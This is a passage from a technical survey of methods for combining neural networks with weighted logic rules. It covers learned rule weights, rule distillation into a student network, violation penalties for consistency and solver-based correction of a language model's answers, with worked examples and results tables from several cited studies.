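The formula does not account for what the network has learned, so it can give a badly wrong weight. Suppose 2% of reports mention an engine failure, and half of all reports mention an emergency landing, whether or not an engine failed. The rule carries no information, but it holds in 99% of reports because its premise is rare. The formula gives it a weight of 3.5, which raises the probability of a landing after a certain engine failure from 0.5 to 0.97. The program can avoid this by calculating s only from groundings with a true premise and comparing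 s with the network's predictions.

Marra and colleagues first tested whether their system could learn how reliable a rule is. They linked pairs of handwritten digits, gave the system a rule that linked digits are consecutive, and then made a growing share of the links random. When all the links were correct, the system recognized every test image. As the links became less reliable, its accuracy fell towards that of the network alone. It matched the network when only about 10% of the links were correct, the share expected by chance, because the system had learned to ignore the useless rule.

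The second test used CiteSeer, a collection of 3,312 scientific papers on six topics. Each topic had a rule that papers on it cite other papers on it. The comparison method, semantic-based regularization, cannot learn weights, so the researchers chose them by trying several values on held-out papers. In one setting, training and test papers were separate and the citations between them were removed. In the other, the program had all the papers and citations during training, but only some of the labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

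| Share of papers used for training | Separate: network | Separate: chosen weights | Separate: learned weights | Together: network | Together: chosen weights | Together: learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 50% | 70.7 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| 10% | 64.5 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 70.3 | 70.8 |

With separate papers, the learned weights helped most when labels were scarce. When all the papers were available, the rules raised accuracy by more than five points, but learning their weights instead of choosing them added at most another 0.6 points. Marra and colleagues attribute the improvements to better weights for each topic. However, the two methods also differ in how they train the network and score the rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of learning the weights.

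Joint training can also make a weight impossible to interpret. Suppose 85% of reports with a certain engine failure mention an emergency landing. The network's logit and the rule's weight should then add up to 1.73, the log-odds of a landing. A logit of 0 with a weight of 1.73, a logit of 1.73 with a weight of 0, and a logit of −1.27 with a weight of 3 all give the same predictions and fit the data equally well. But if a designer later removes the rule, the network with the logit of −1.27 gives a landing a probability of only 0.22, because the network and the weight had compensated for each other's errors.

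The simplest way to prevent this is to train the network first, freeze its parameters, and then learn the rules' weights. Dickens and colleagues call this modular learning and note that it works with every kind of connection between network and rules. But it requires labels for the network's own outputs, and the rules cannot improve the network. It may also end with a higher loss than joint training, which can adjust both parts.

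Joint training needs a carefully chosen loss, as Dickens and colleagues show for NeuPSL, which extends PSL to neural networks. PSL gives each possible answer an energy, the sum of its weighted violations, and predicts the answer with the lowest energy. If the loss is just the energy of the correct answer, training can reduce it to zero by setting every weight to zero, which gives wrong answers zero energy too and makes the rules useless. Subtracting the energy of the predicted answer does not remove this solution, because the difference is then also zero.

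Another training method compares the predicted answer itself with the label. This nests one optimization inside another, because finding the prediction is already an optimization, and calculating the prediction's gradient directly can require second derivatives. One algorithm avoids this by starting from the correct answers and allowing their energy to exceed the minimum by a fixed tolerance. It adjusts the weights, the network and the answers together, then halves the tolerance and repeats. As the tolerance shrinks, the answers used in the loss get closer to those the system would actually predict. Training this way can make predictions more accurate, but it does not determine how much of the effect should come from a logit and how much from a weight.

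### Confidence that depends on the input

Giving each rule a single confidence assumes that the rule is equally reliable wherever it applies. Awasthi and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "highly recommend". The rule fails on a review whose writer would highly recommend a phone if the service were not so poor. Lowering the rule's confidence would also weaken it on the reviews it labels correctly.

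They therefore trained a second network to estimate, for each input, the probability c that a rule applies. The rules in their method come from people who label an example and then generalize it, so each rule has at least one input where it is known to be right. Labelled examples that contradict the rule show where c should be 0. If m is the main network's probability for the label that the rule assigns, the penalty on unlabelled inputs is

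−log( 1 − c · (1 − m) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the Reichenbach truth value of "if the rule applies, its label is correct". When c is close to 0, the penalty almost disappears, so the rule has almost no influence on that input.

The table compares this method with two others. Snorkel learns one weight per rule from how the rules agree, and uses the weighted labels for training. The version of posterior regularization in the table also has a second network for c, but trains both networks to match a distribution corrected by the rules. The last three columns show the change in score relative to training on the labelled examples alone. Scores are F1 for restaurant searches and text messages, and accuracy otherwise.

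| Task | Correct rule labels | Labelled examples only | One weight per rule | Posterior regularization | Confidence per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 63.8% | 72.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| Restaurant searches | 80.7% | 73.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Spam in video comments | 78.6% | 90.9 | +2.7 | −2.9 | +3.2 |
| Spam in text messages | 97.3% | 89.0 | +3.5 | +1.8 | +4.2 |
| Income from census data | 84.1% | 79.4 | +1.0 | −0.8 | +1.7 |

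The advantage over one weight per rule was large only for questions, where the rules were least reliable. Generalizing the 68 labelled questions into 68 rules took 90 minutes. When the second network discarded the cases where it predicted a rule did not apply, the share of correct rule labels rose from 64% to 98%. The advantage on questions shrank as Awasthi and colleagues added labelled examples. On the two spam tasks, it was less than one point, smaller than the variation between training runs.

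These rules assign a label to a single input, such as a topic to a question, and do not connect several outputs as "an engine failure implies an emergency landing" does. The same idea could apply to rules that connect outputs, for instance by letting the confidence depend on the type of aircraft. But the second network needs examples of where a rule fails, and rare events may provide very few.

### Confidence from a language model's uncertainty

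If a language model translates text into logic, there may be no expert to state a confidence and no data to learn one from. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, take it from the model's uncertainty during the translation. Their system, SSR, answers logic puzzles by having a language model write the facts and rules as formulas, which a solver then checks for consistency. Each formula φ gets the weight

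w(φ) = exp( −H(φ) )

where H is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the tokens, the pieces of text that make up the formula. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, which gives a weight of 1. If the model hesitated evenly between two tokens at every step, H would be ln 2 and the weight 0.5.

The weights matter only if the formulas contradict each other or rule out every possible answer. The solver then keeps the consistent set of formulas with the greatest total weight and drops the rest. If the formulas rule out every answer, it finds the heaviest consistent set for each answer and chooses the answer whose set has the greatest total weight. A dropped formula no longer affects the answer, whereas a violated rule in the reweighting formula still affects the probabilities of all the outcomes.

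Even a translation with no uncertainty gets a weight of only 1, so these weights are not log-odds. Two formulas with weights of 0.6 can together outweigh one with a weight of 1. The entropy also measures uncertainty about wording rather than meaning. A model may split its probability between two equally good names for a predicate, which lowers the weight of a correct formula, or it may leave out a "not" with high probability, which gives a wrong formula a high weight.

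The entropy weights made little difference in the experiments. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested SSR with the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 problems from each of four collections, then repeated the test with equal weights for every formula. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5% on one collection (three problems) and from 64.5% to 64.0% on another (one problem), and did not change on the other two. They suggest that the weights may matter mainly when two answers would otherwise be tied. Removing a simple filter that discards malformed formulas before solving had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on the hardest collection from 64.5% to 48.0%.

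In 14 of 16 combinations of model and collection, SSR as a whole was more accurate than Logic-LM, an earlier method that passes the translated formulas to a solver as hard constraints. But SSR also asks the language model to confirm missing facts and falls back on ordinary step-by-step reasoning when a translation is badly damaged. The comparison with equal weights shows that most of SSR's advantage over Logic-LM does not come from the confidences.

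## Training a network to imitate its rule-adjusted predictions

Projection requires evaluating the rules on each input, which may be slow or impossible once a network is in use. Hu and colleagues therefore tried to encode the rules in the network's parameters by distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Their student is the network (p), and their teacher is the network's output after projection (q).

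### The training loop

In earlier forms of distillation, a finished teacher trained a student afterwards. In this method the two change together. At each step, the program runs the current network on a small batch of labelled examples, and multiplies the resulting probabilities by the exponential factor derived earlier to get q. It then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

(1 − π) · ℓ(true label, p) + π · ℓ(q, p)

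where ℓ is the cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when p matches its target, and π is the teacher's share of the loss. The extra work is small if each rule concerns a single example, because the program needs only a few more network outputs to score the rules.

An untrained network is a poor teacher, so π, the teacher's share of the training loss, starts at zero and rises. For film reviews, Hu and colleagues set π to 1 − 0.95^t, where t is the number of passes through the training data. It reaches 0.40 after ten passes and exceeds one half from the fourteenth. For finding names in text, π rises faster but stops at 0.9 so that the true labels keep some influence, because the rule about names in lists is unreliable.

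### One sentence with "but"

Suppose a review has the form "A but B", and the network gives the whole sentence a 0.7 probability of being positive but clause B only 0.2. Under the "but" rule, the sentence should have the same sentiment as clause B. With the averaging conjunction that Hu and colleagues used, the rule's truth value is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 if the sentence is positive and (2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.9 if it is negative. At a weight of 6, this difference of 0.3 lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 1.8, from 0.85 to −0.95, so the teacher gives the sentence a 0.28 probability of being positive.

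The Łukasiewicz "and", which is probably more intuitive according to a footnote in the same paper, gives truth values of 0.2 and 0.8. The log-odds then fall by 3.6, and the teacher's probability that the sentence is positive is 0.06. Both teachers classify the sentence as negative, but the second does so with much higher confidence.

The effect on the student also depends on the true label. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two parts of the loss combine into a single target, (1 − π) times the label plus π times q. After ten passes, π is 0.4, and the averaging conjunction gives a q of 0.28 for "positive". If the review is really negative, the target for "positive" is 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11. Labels alone would set it to 0, so the teacher slightly weakens the correction on a sentence that follows the rule. If the review is an exception and really positive, the target is 0.6 + 0.11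 = 0.71. The network already predicts 0.7, so it learns almost nothing from the exception.

When a sentence has no "but", the teacher's output equals the student's, so the label has only 60% of its normal effect. Distillation on labelled data therefore mostly changes how much each sentence influences training. Sentences that follow the rule gain influence relative to those without "but", while exceptions to the rule lose influence.

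True labels also stop the rule from growing stronger with each round of imitation. In the engine failure example, a weight of 2 lowers the probability of a violation from 0.63 to 0.19. If a student matched that teacher exactly, the next teacher would apply the same factor again and lower the probability to 0.03, as if the weight were 4. Repeated rounds without labels would therefore turn a soft rule into a hard one. Labels make the student settle at a compromise, but it can still be biased. If 30% of sentences like the one above are really positive, the rule lowers the log-odds by 1.8 each time, and the teacher's share stays at one half, the student settles at a probability of about 0.17 instead of 0.30.

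Hu and colleagues found it crucial to use the same labelled examples in both parts of the loss. In their comparison, posterior regularization applied the rule only to unlabelled sentences and reached 81.5% accuracy when 5% of the training sentences had labels. With the same training data, their teacher reached 82.7%, but their student reached only 81.7%.

### The results of 2016

The main test used the film-review sentences described earlier (SST2, with 6,920 training sentences). The base network, a small convolutional network, reached 87.2% accuracy, the student 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%. Only one other system in the comparison beat the teacher, at 89.4%. The gains were smaller on two other collections. Accuracy on another set of film reviews rose from 81.3% to 81.6% for the student and 81.7% for the teacher, and accuracy on product reviews rose from 84.3% to 85.0% for the student and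 85.3% for the teacher.

Hu and colleagues also tried other ways of using the same rule on SST2. Training the network to maximise the accuracy of its projected output gave 88.3%, slightly more than projecting an already trained network, but the network scored only 85.1% without the projection. It had come to rely on the rule for corrections, and its less accurate predictions for clause B made the rule itself less accurate. Distilling that system into a new network gave 87.9%. Imitation during training was more accurate than any of these methods.

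On CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news sentences for testing the recognition of names in text, the base network had an F1 score of 89.55, the student 89.93 and the teacher 91.18. The student's improvement over the base network was about a quarter of the teacher's, compared with about three quarters on SST2.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of rule. A film review has one label, so a student can in principle copy the teacher's distribution exactly. The tagging rules connect the tags of neighbouring words, and sometimes names in different sentences, but the student predicts each tag largely separately. Suppose the teacher gives a two-word name a 0.5 probability of being a person, 0.5 of being an organization, and zero of being a mixture of the two. A student that copies these probabilities word by word gives each type 0.5 at each word, so half of its probability goes to impossible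 mixtures, as in the earlier damaged report example.

Using only the rules about neighbouring tags raised the teacher's F1 by 1.56 points and the student's by 0.25, which supports this explanation. A designer who needs outputs to be consistent with each other therefore has to keep applying such rules at prediction time or use a network that can represent the dependencies between them.

### A hundred runs instead of one

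A network's accuracy depends partly on its random seed, the number that sets its starting parameters and other random choices in training. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, trained the same base network with 100 seeds, using only the labels of whole sentences. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. Differences between seeds could therefore account for the 1.6 points by which the student beat the base network in 2016.

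They then ran the published code of Hu and colleagues with 100 seeds for each combination of distillation and projection, this time including SST2's phrase labels. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Training | Rule applied at prediction | Reported in 2016 | Average of 100 seeds | "But" sentences, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation | No | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
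| Labels only | Yes | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Distillation | Yes | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

The averages reverse the 2016 conclusion. Projection alone raised accuracy by 1.07 points, while distillation alone raised it by about 0.3. When the rule was applied at prediction time, adding distillation barely improved overall accuracy and slightly lowered accuracy on the "but" sentences.

The two columns of averages also agree. About 210 test sentences have the "A but B" form, so the 9.31-point improvement on them equals between 19 and 20 more correct sentences. The 1.07-point improvement on all 1,821 test sentences equals the same number because projection leaves every other sentence unchanged. Distillation alone corrected about four "but" sentences.

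In a separate set of runs with whole-sentence labels only, Krishna and colleagues found that projection made a statistically significant difference and distillation did not. Projection helped less in these runs, raising accuracy on "but" sentences from 78.69% to 83.40%, probably because the network had no phrase labels to teach it to classify fragments such as clause B. The rule can be only as accurate as the network's classification of that clause.

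### When the rule adds something

The same study replaced the network's word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, with ELMo embeddings. ELMo is a language model trained on a large amount of text, and it computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. With ELMo and no rule, accuracy on "but" sentences was 86.51%, higher than the base network reached with the rule in the comparable runs. Adding projection raised it only to 87.20%, which was not a statistically significant difference, so training on so much text had apparently already taught the network most of what the rule would add.

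Krishna and colleagues measured the KL divergence from p to q, averaged over the "but" sentences and all seeds. It was 0.27 for the base network, 0.26 after distillation and 0.13 with ELMo, so distillation barely moved the network towards the rule it was supposed to learn. The measure requires no labels, so it is a convenient first check of whether a rule would change the network's predictions.

However, a large divergence does not mean that the rule would correct mistakes. If a network gives a sentence a 0.8 probability of being positive and clause B 0.9, its predictions already agree with the rule. Krishna and colleagues' form of the rule, which uses the second pair of truth values above, still raises the sentence's probability to 0.998, a divergence of 0.21. ELMo's lower figure may therefore partly reflect more confident predictions. The divergence is also zero when the network gives clause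 B a probability of exactly 0.5, because the rule then favours neither label. A more direct test is to take a labelled sample, find the examples where p and q predict different labels, and check which is right.

Krishna and colleagues also studied sentences that are hard even for people to classify. Nine raters scored each of the 447 test sentences containing "but" or a negation as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). The researchers averaged the scores and removed sentences whose average was too close to the middle. As they tightened this cutoff, projection helped every model less. When they kept only sentences with an average above 0.85 or below 0.15, projection lowered the average accuracy on "but" sentences.

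A plausible reason is that the network already judges clear sentences well, so replacing its judgement of the whole sentence with its judgement of a fragment introduces new errors. Accuracy without the rule was higher on the clear sentences. But the strictest thresholds leave few sentences, since at 0.90 the raters' averages put 234 of the 447 in the neutral group.

The ratings also showed that some SST2 labels are doubtful. One review praises two actors' performances, then complains after the "but" that the story fails to create interest. SST2 labels it positive, but five of the nine raters called it negative and one called it positive. The rule would be scored as wrong on this sentence, although most of the raters agreed with the rule. The test set has about 210 "but" sentences, so a few such labels can noticeably change the measured benefit.

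### Later tests of the "but" rule

If the rule is right, a simpler way to use it is to delete everything before "but". *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek, 2020) compares this with distillation on the three review collections. The table gives percentage accuracy on "but" sentences only.

| Collection | "But" sentences | Labels only | Rule distillation | Clause B only |
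|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 210 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 |
| Other film reviews | 1,603 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| Product reviews | 413 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 69.2 |

On SST2, deleting clause A did about as well as projection did in the averaged runs. Hu and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same idea, with an overall accuracy of 87.3% against 87.2% for the base network. The difference between the two findings is another sign of how much single results on this test set vary. On product reviews, accuracy was lower when the rule was used more strictly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the rule does not carry over to every kind of text, but the decline is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals for those reviews extend four to six points either way.

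Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023), in *PERCY*, ran a larger test of 20 classifiers, each trained with and without distillation. They combined two kinds of network with five kinds of word vectors, including those of ELMo and the later language model BERT, and either froze the vectors or trained them further. They tested the classifiers on film reviews and tweets that contained "but", "yet", "though" or "while". Distillation gave the higher accuracy in 17 of the 40 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The two best networks on film reviews, both with BERT vectors, had an accuracy of 98.33% with and without distillation.

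Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers' correct predictions relied on the decisive clause. They used methods that estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction, and counted a sentence only if the prediction was correct and the decisive clause contributed significantly more than the other. No classifier scored above 25% of the sentences, and these scores had almost no correlation with accuracy. A review can contain negative words on both sides of "but", so a classifier can label it correctly without using the contrast. The 25% figure is probably too low, because a significant difference is hard to establish between two clauses of a few words each. The estimates of each word's contribution are also imperfect.

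Part of the trouble is that the rule assumes "but" connects opposite sentiments, which is not always true. If both clauses are positive, clause A contains useful evidence. In *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers* (2023), the same three researchers trained an additional network to predict whether the clauses really contrast. If it predicts a contrast, it hides the less important clause from the classifier. Otherwise, the classifier sees the whole sentence. On tweets with a contrast, this method scored higher than distillation and ELMo for all six types of network they tried, on a measure that requires the classifier to answer correctly and rely on the right clause.

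The selection of tweets suited the rule, though. The researchers checked each candidate tweet with a sentiment program and discarded it if the clause favoured by the rule did not match the tweet's overall label. The data therefore contained few exceptions to the rule, so the experiment cannot show how well the method would handle them.

### Rules and unreliable labels

The teacher adds little when the labels are correct, but it could contribute more when they are doubtful. In *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this on data labelled by paid online workers who often disagreed. Their film-review data had 4,999 training sentences with 27,747 labels from 203 workers. Their name-finding data had 5,985 training sentences labelled by 47 workers, whose F1 scores ranged from 17.6 to 89.1.

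Their program estimates how often each worker confuses one label with another. It uses Bayes' theorem to combine these error rates with the network's prediction, which gives a probability for each possible true label. Projection then adjusts those probabilities towards the rules, and the network trains on a mixture of the original and adjusted probabilities. The program also uses this mixture to update its estimates of the workers' error rates. A rule can therefore correct a training label, and a worker whose labels often break the rules loses influence.

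The table shows averages over 50 runs for sentiment and 30 for names. In the rows with altered rules, the sentiment rule used "however" instead of "but", and the rule for names allowed each tag to follow only one kind of tag. For example, a tag for the inside of a name had to follow one for its beginning, which penalizes every name of three or more words.

| Training labels and rules | Sentiment accuracy | Names, F1 |
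|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no rules | 78.08 | 53.89 |
| Majority vote, rules at prediction only | 78.83 | 46.77 |
| Estimated labels, no rules | 78.47 | 60.11 |
| Estimated labels, distillation, student | 78.85 | 62.69 |
| Estimated labels, distillation, teacher | 79.22 | 64.06 |
| Altered rules, student | 78.79 | 50.71 |
| Altered rules, teacher | 78.79 | 1.23 |
| True labels, no rules | 79.26 | 72.98 |

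For names, distillation improved the student by 2.6 points. It also raised the F1 of the estimated training labels from 75.3 to 79.1, so the rules were improving the training data. Applying the rules only at prediction time, to a network trained on majority votes, lowered its score by seven points. This is the best evidence that using rules during training can provide a benefit that projection alone does not.

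The evidence is weaker for sentiment. There were more than five labels per sentence, so the workers' votes already gave the right answer in most cases, and even training on the true labels reached only 79.26%. With the "however" rule, student and teacher scored the same, which suggests that the rule changed almost no test predictions. Yet that student still had most of the 0.4-point gain over training without rules that the student had with the "but" rule, so much of that gain probably came from chance or some other difference in training.

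The altered tagging rules show the risk of applying rules at prediction time. They made the teacher's output almost useless. The student, which also learned from the workers' labels, scored about nine points lower than with no rules.

### Distillation in work of 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Reason* (2026), a paper on image recognition, lists distillation among earlier ways to add rules to a network. Its own method builds the rules into the model as a component that training signals can pass through, and it uses no separate teacher.

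A rule can be distilled into a language model without being written in logic. *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that first gives a language model a rule in ordinary prose, then trains the model to reproduce the internal signals that the rule caused. The paper reports that this required fewer samples and generalized better than learning from examples. However, the rule has no explicit weight, so a designer cannot calculate in advance how far it should shift a given probability.

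The teacher's formula also appears in reinforcement learning for language models. When training maximizes a reward but penalizes divergence from a reference model, the optimal distribution is proportional to the reference model's distribution times exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is minus the total weighted violation and β is 1, this target is the adjusted distribution q. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that training on example outputs weighted by exp(reward/β) fits a model to the target. The reference model usually stays fixed, whereas Hu and colleagues recompute their teacher from the student at every step. A fixed reference applies the rule's factor only once, so the factor does not accumulate as it would in their method without true labels.

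## Penalising rule violations in training to make answers consistent

Distillation needs a teacher, so the program has to compute the adjusted distribution at every training step. A simpler method adds the violations directly to the training loss:

total loss = label loss + β · Σ w · v

Here v is the violation of a grounding, scored from the network's current probabilities, and w is its weight. The coefficient β sets how much the rules count relative to the labels, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Because v depends only on predictions, the penalty also works on unlabelled examples. The finished network runs as fast as one trained without rules, but it can still break the rules.

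### The penalty on aviation safety reports

Al Machot and Al Machot used this loss in NASP-T, their classifier for aviation safety reports. They took some rules from the training labels, using the share of reports with the premise that also had the conclusion as the weight ω, and added others from knowledge of aviation. For a set of |R| rules, the penalty is

β · (1/|R|) · Σ ω · mean of max(0, p_a − p_b)

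where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of a rule's premise and conclusion, and the mean runs over the reports.

In the running example, the network assigns 0.9 to an engine failure and 0.3 to an emergency landing, and the rule's weight is 0.85. The weighted violation is 0.85 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.51. If this is the only rule and β is 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.46. If the report mentions both events, the label loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = 1.31, and the total loss is 1.77.

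Suppose instead that the report mentions a failure but no landing. The label then pushes the landing's logit down with a gradient of 0.30, and the penalty pushes it up with one of 0.16, which roughly halves the correction on this exception. On an unlabelled report, there would be no label gradient to oppose the penalty.

Al Machot and Al Machot also used the rules to enlarge the training set by 10% to 15%. When a report's labels included a rule's premise but not its conclusion, they added a copy of the report with the conclusion as an extra label. The network therefore trains on the same text with and without the label "emergency landing", which raises the label's predicted probability even if the original labels were correct.

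They tested two pretrained language models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa-v3, on 7,077 reports. In the table, micro-F1 pools all labels, so common labels count more, while macro-F1 weights every label equally. The rows with a penalty also include the added copies.

| Model | β | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Violations | Violations per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | none | 0.632 | 0.589 | 323 | 45.6 |
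| DistilBERT | 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.587 | 332 | 46.9 |
| DistilBERT | 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.589 | 101 | 14.3 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.588 | 44 | 6.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | none | 0.506 | 0.448 | 1,159 | 163.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.487 | 797 | 112.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9 | 0.296 | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |

With DistilBERT, the strongest penalty removed 86% of the violations and left accuracy unchanged. The added copies probably contributed little, because at a β of 0.1 the network trained on them broke the rules slightly more often than the baseline, but no run used the copies alone. The reduction carried over to new reports, though only for the rules used in training.

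DeBERTa reached zero violations at the two higher settings because its predictions had become almost useless. Its macro-F1 was about 0.07, so it probably gave nearly every report the same few common labels.

Zero violations is also the wrong target for soft rules. If a rule has a confidence of 0.85, about 15 of every 100 real engine failures have no emergency landing, and a classifier that never breaks the rule must mislabel some of those reports. Al Machot and Al Machot do not report how many violations the true labels contain, so it is unclear whether 44 violations is closer to the correct number than 323.

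### How a consistency score can mislead

A plain count of violations can hide that a classifier has stopped predicting a rule's premise. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a global violation rate, which is the share of all examples that break a rule, and a conditional violation rate, which is the same share among only those examples where the model predicts the premise.

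Suppose a classifier predicts an engine failure in 100 of 1,000 reports and omits the landing in 40 of them. The global rate is 4% and the conditional rate is 40%. If the classifier predicts only ten failures after further training and omits the landing in four of them, the global rate falls to 0.4% but the conditional rate is still 40%. The table above gives violations per 1,000 reports, which is a global measure, and Al Machot and Al Machot do not report the conditional rate.

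The conditional rate can also mislead. A model that answers "yes" to every question satisfies every implication between positive statements. One that always answers "no" never predicts that a premise is true, so it has no violations. The first model does violate rules that forbid two statements from being true together, and the second violates rules that require at least one of several statements to be true. A model that satisfies all of these rules can still be wrong, so a consistency score means little without a measure of accuracy.

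Rules also differ in how easy they are to satisfy by chance. Random answers, for example, satisfy an implication 75% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* corrects for this with the score

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the probability that the rule holds under the model's predictions, and s₀ is the share of combinations that satisfy it. The score is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect satisfaction. In the running example, s is 0.37, which gives (0.37 − 0.75)/0.25 = −1.52, far below chance. The correction makes different rules comparable, but a model that always answers "no" still gets a perfect 1 on an implication.

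### Symmetry and transitivity in text inference

Li and colleagues tested the penalty on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They found that a classifier built on the language model BERT scored about 90% on a standard test but often contradicted itself. For unlabelled triples of sentences (P, H, Z) where it predicted that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it failed to predict that P contradicts Z about 46% of the time.

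They wrote two kinds of rules. Under symmetry, P contradicts H if and only if H contradicts P. Transitivity consists of four rules about three sentences, including the one just described. With c for the predicted probability of contradiction, the symmetry penalty for a pair is

| ln c(P,H) − ln c(H,P) |

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.2 give the same penalty (1.39) as 0.008 and 0.002. Nearly every pair therefore contributes to training, even if the model predicts no contradiction in either direction. Li and colleagues also point out that ordinary label loss is a special case of their method, in which each label is a rule whose premise is always true.

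The unlabelled data consisted of swapped copies of the labelled pairs, plus 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples of image captions drawn at random from the same topic. Each kind of data had its own coefficient. For the caption pairs, the coefficient was 0.00001 when the model was trained with 1% of the labels and 0.1 when it was trained with all of them. Larger values made the model clearly less accurate on held-out data, so a coefficient that suits a large labelled set can be far too large for a small one.

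The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. SNLI and MultiNLI are the two labelled collections. The violation rates come from a separate set of 100,000 caption examples. In cells with two numbers, the first is the global violation rate and the second is the conditional rate.

| Labels used | Penalties | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry violations | Transitivity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
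| 1% | none | 80.3 | 71.0 | 32.4 / 75.0 | 3.9 / 12.8 |
| 1% | both | 80.6 | 71.1 | 7.8 / 34.0 | 2.6 / 10.4 |
| 100% | none | 90.3 | 84.0 | 19.3 / 59.7 | 4.5 / 15.2 |
| 100% | symmetry | 90.5 | 84.3 | 1.4 / 26.8 | 1.3 / 6.3 |
| 100% | both | 90.2 | 84.2 | 1.1 / 25.5 | 0.6 / 4.2 |

The penalties sharply reduced violations and hardly changed accuracy. Adding more labels did not have the same effect. A model trained on all the labels with no penalty broke the symmetry rule more often than one trained on 1% of the labels with both penalties.

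With all the labels, the global rate of symmetry violations fell by 94%, but the conditional rate fell by only 57%. Much of the difference comes from the model predicting fewer contradictions. In one run, the number of caption pairs with a predicted contradiction in at least one direction fell from about 26,800 to 5,300. For the rule that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z, the global rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, while the conditional rate fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. The model still broke this rule almost half the time it applied, but the rule now applied to about 0.4% of triples instead of 3.6%.

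This may have been the right correction, since randomly paired captions are mostly unrelated and "neutral" is often the correct label, but the captions have no labels to confirm it. Li and colleagues report that with no labelled data, the two penalties can push every prediction to "neutral", which satisfies all the rules.

Training with only the symmetry penalty also made answers more consistent with the transitivity rule, which was not used in training. The conditional rate of transitivity violations fell from 15.2% to 6.3%. Most of this reduction depended on the caption pairs, which resemble the test examples. With only the swapped copies of labelled pairs, the rate was 11.6%.

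*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* offers a possible reason why such penalties add little accuracy. An implication between two statements rules out one of the four combinations of their truth values, which gives 0.415 bits of information. Labels for both statements identify the exact combination, which gives 2 bits. This argument is theoretical, and the paper does not train models to test it.

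### Correcting a language model's answers afterwards

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used weighted rules to correct a question-answering model's contradictory answers without changing the model. They asked Macaw, a language model with 770 million parameters, yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. Their 2,612 rules included implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and exclusions, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish".

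A solver then looks for the set of answers that minimises the total weight of violated constraints. The model's answers are also constraints, weighted by its confidence. Suppose it answers that a poodle is a dog, with a weight of 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with a weight of 0.6, while the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. The violated weight is 0.8 if both answers are kept, 0.9 if the first is changed and 0.6 if the second is changed, so the solver changes the second answer to "a poodle has a tail". This is the same calculation as finding the most probable world in a Markov logic network.

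After all the questions, the solver had raised consistency (here 100% minus the conditional violation rate) from 72.5% to 96.0% and the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8. Kassner and colleagues also tried reminding the model of its related answers before each new question. Reminders alone gave a consistency of 81.0% and an F1 of 79.5, and combining them with the solver gave 97.0% and 86.6.

Accuracy rose with consistency partly because Macaw made the kind of mistakes that exclusion rules are well suited to catching. It recognized about 98% of the true statements but also accepted many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. The test also favoured the method. Kassner and colleagues labelled some basic facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same implications and exclusions that the solver used, so an answer that agreed with the rules was more likely to count as correct.

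The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because rats have tails, catch mice and share other traits with cats. Each trait was weak evidence, but their combined weight exceeded that of the strong rule against a rat being a cat, as with the many agreeing neighbours in Markov logic.

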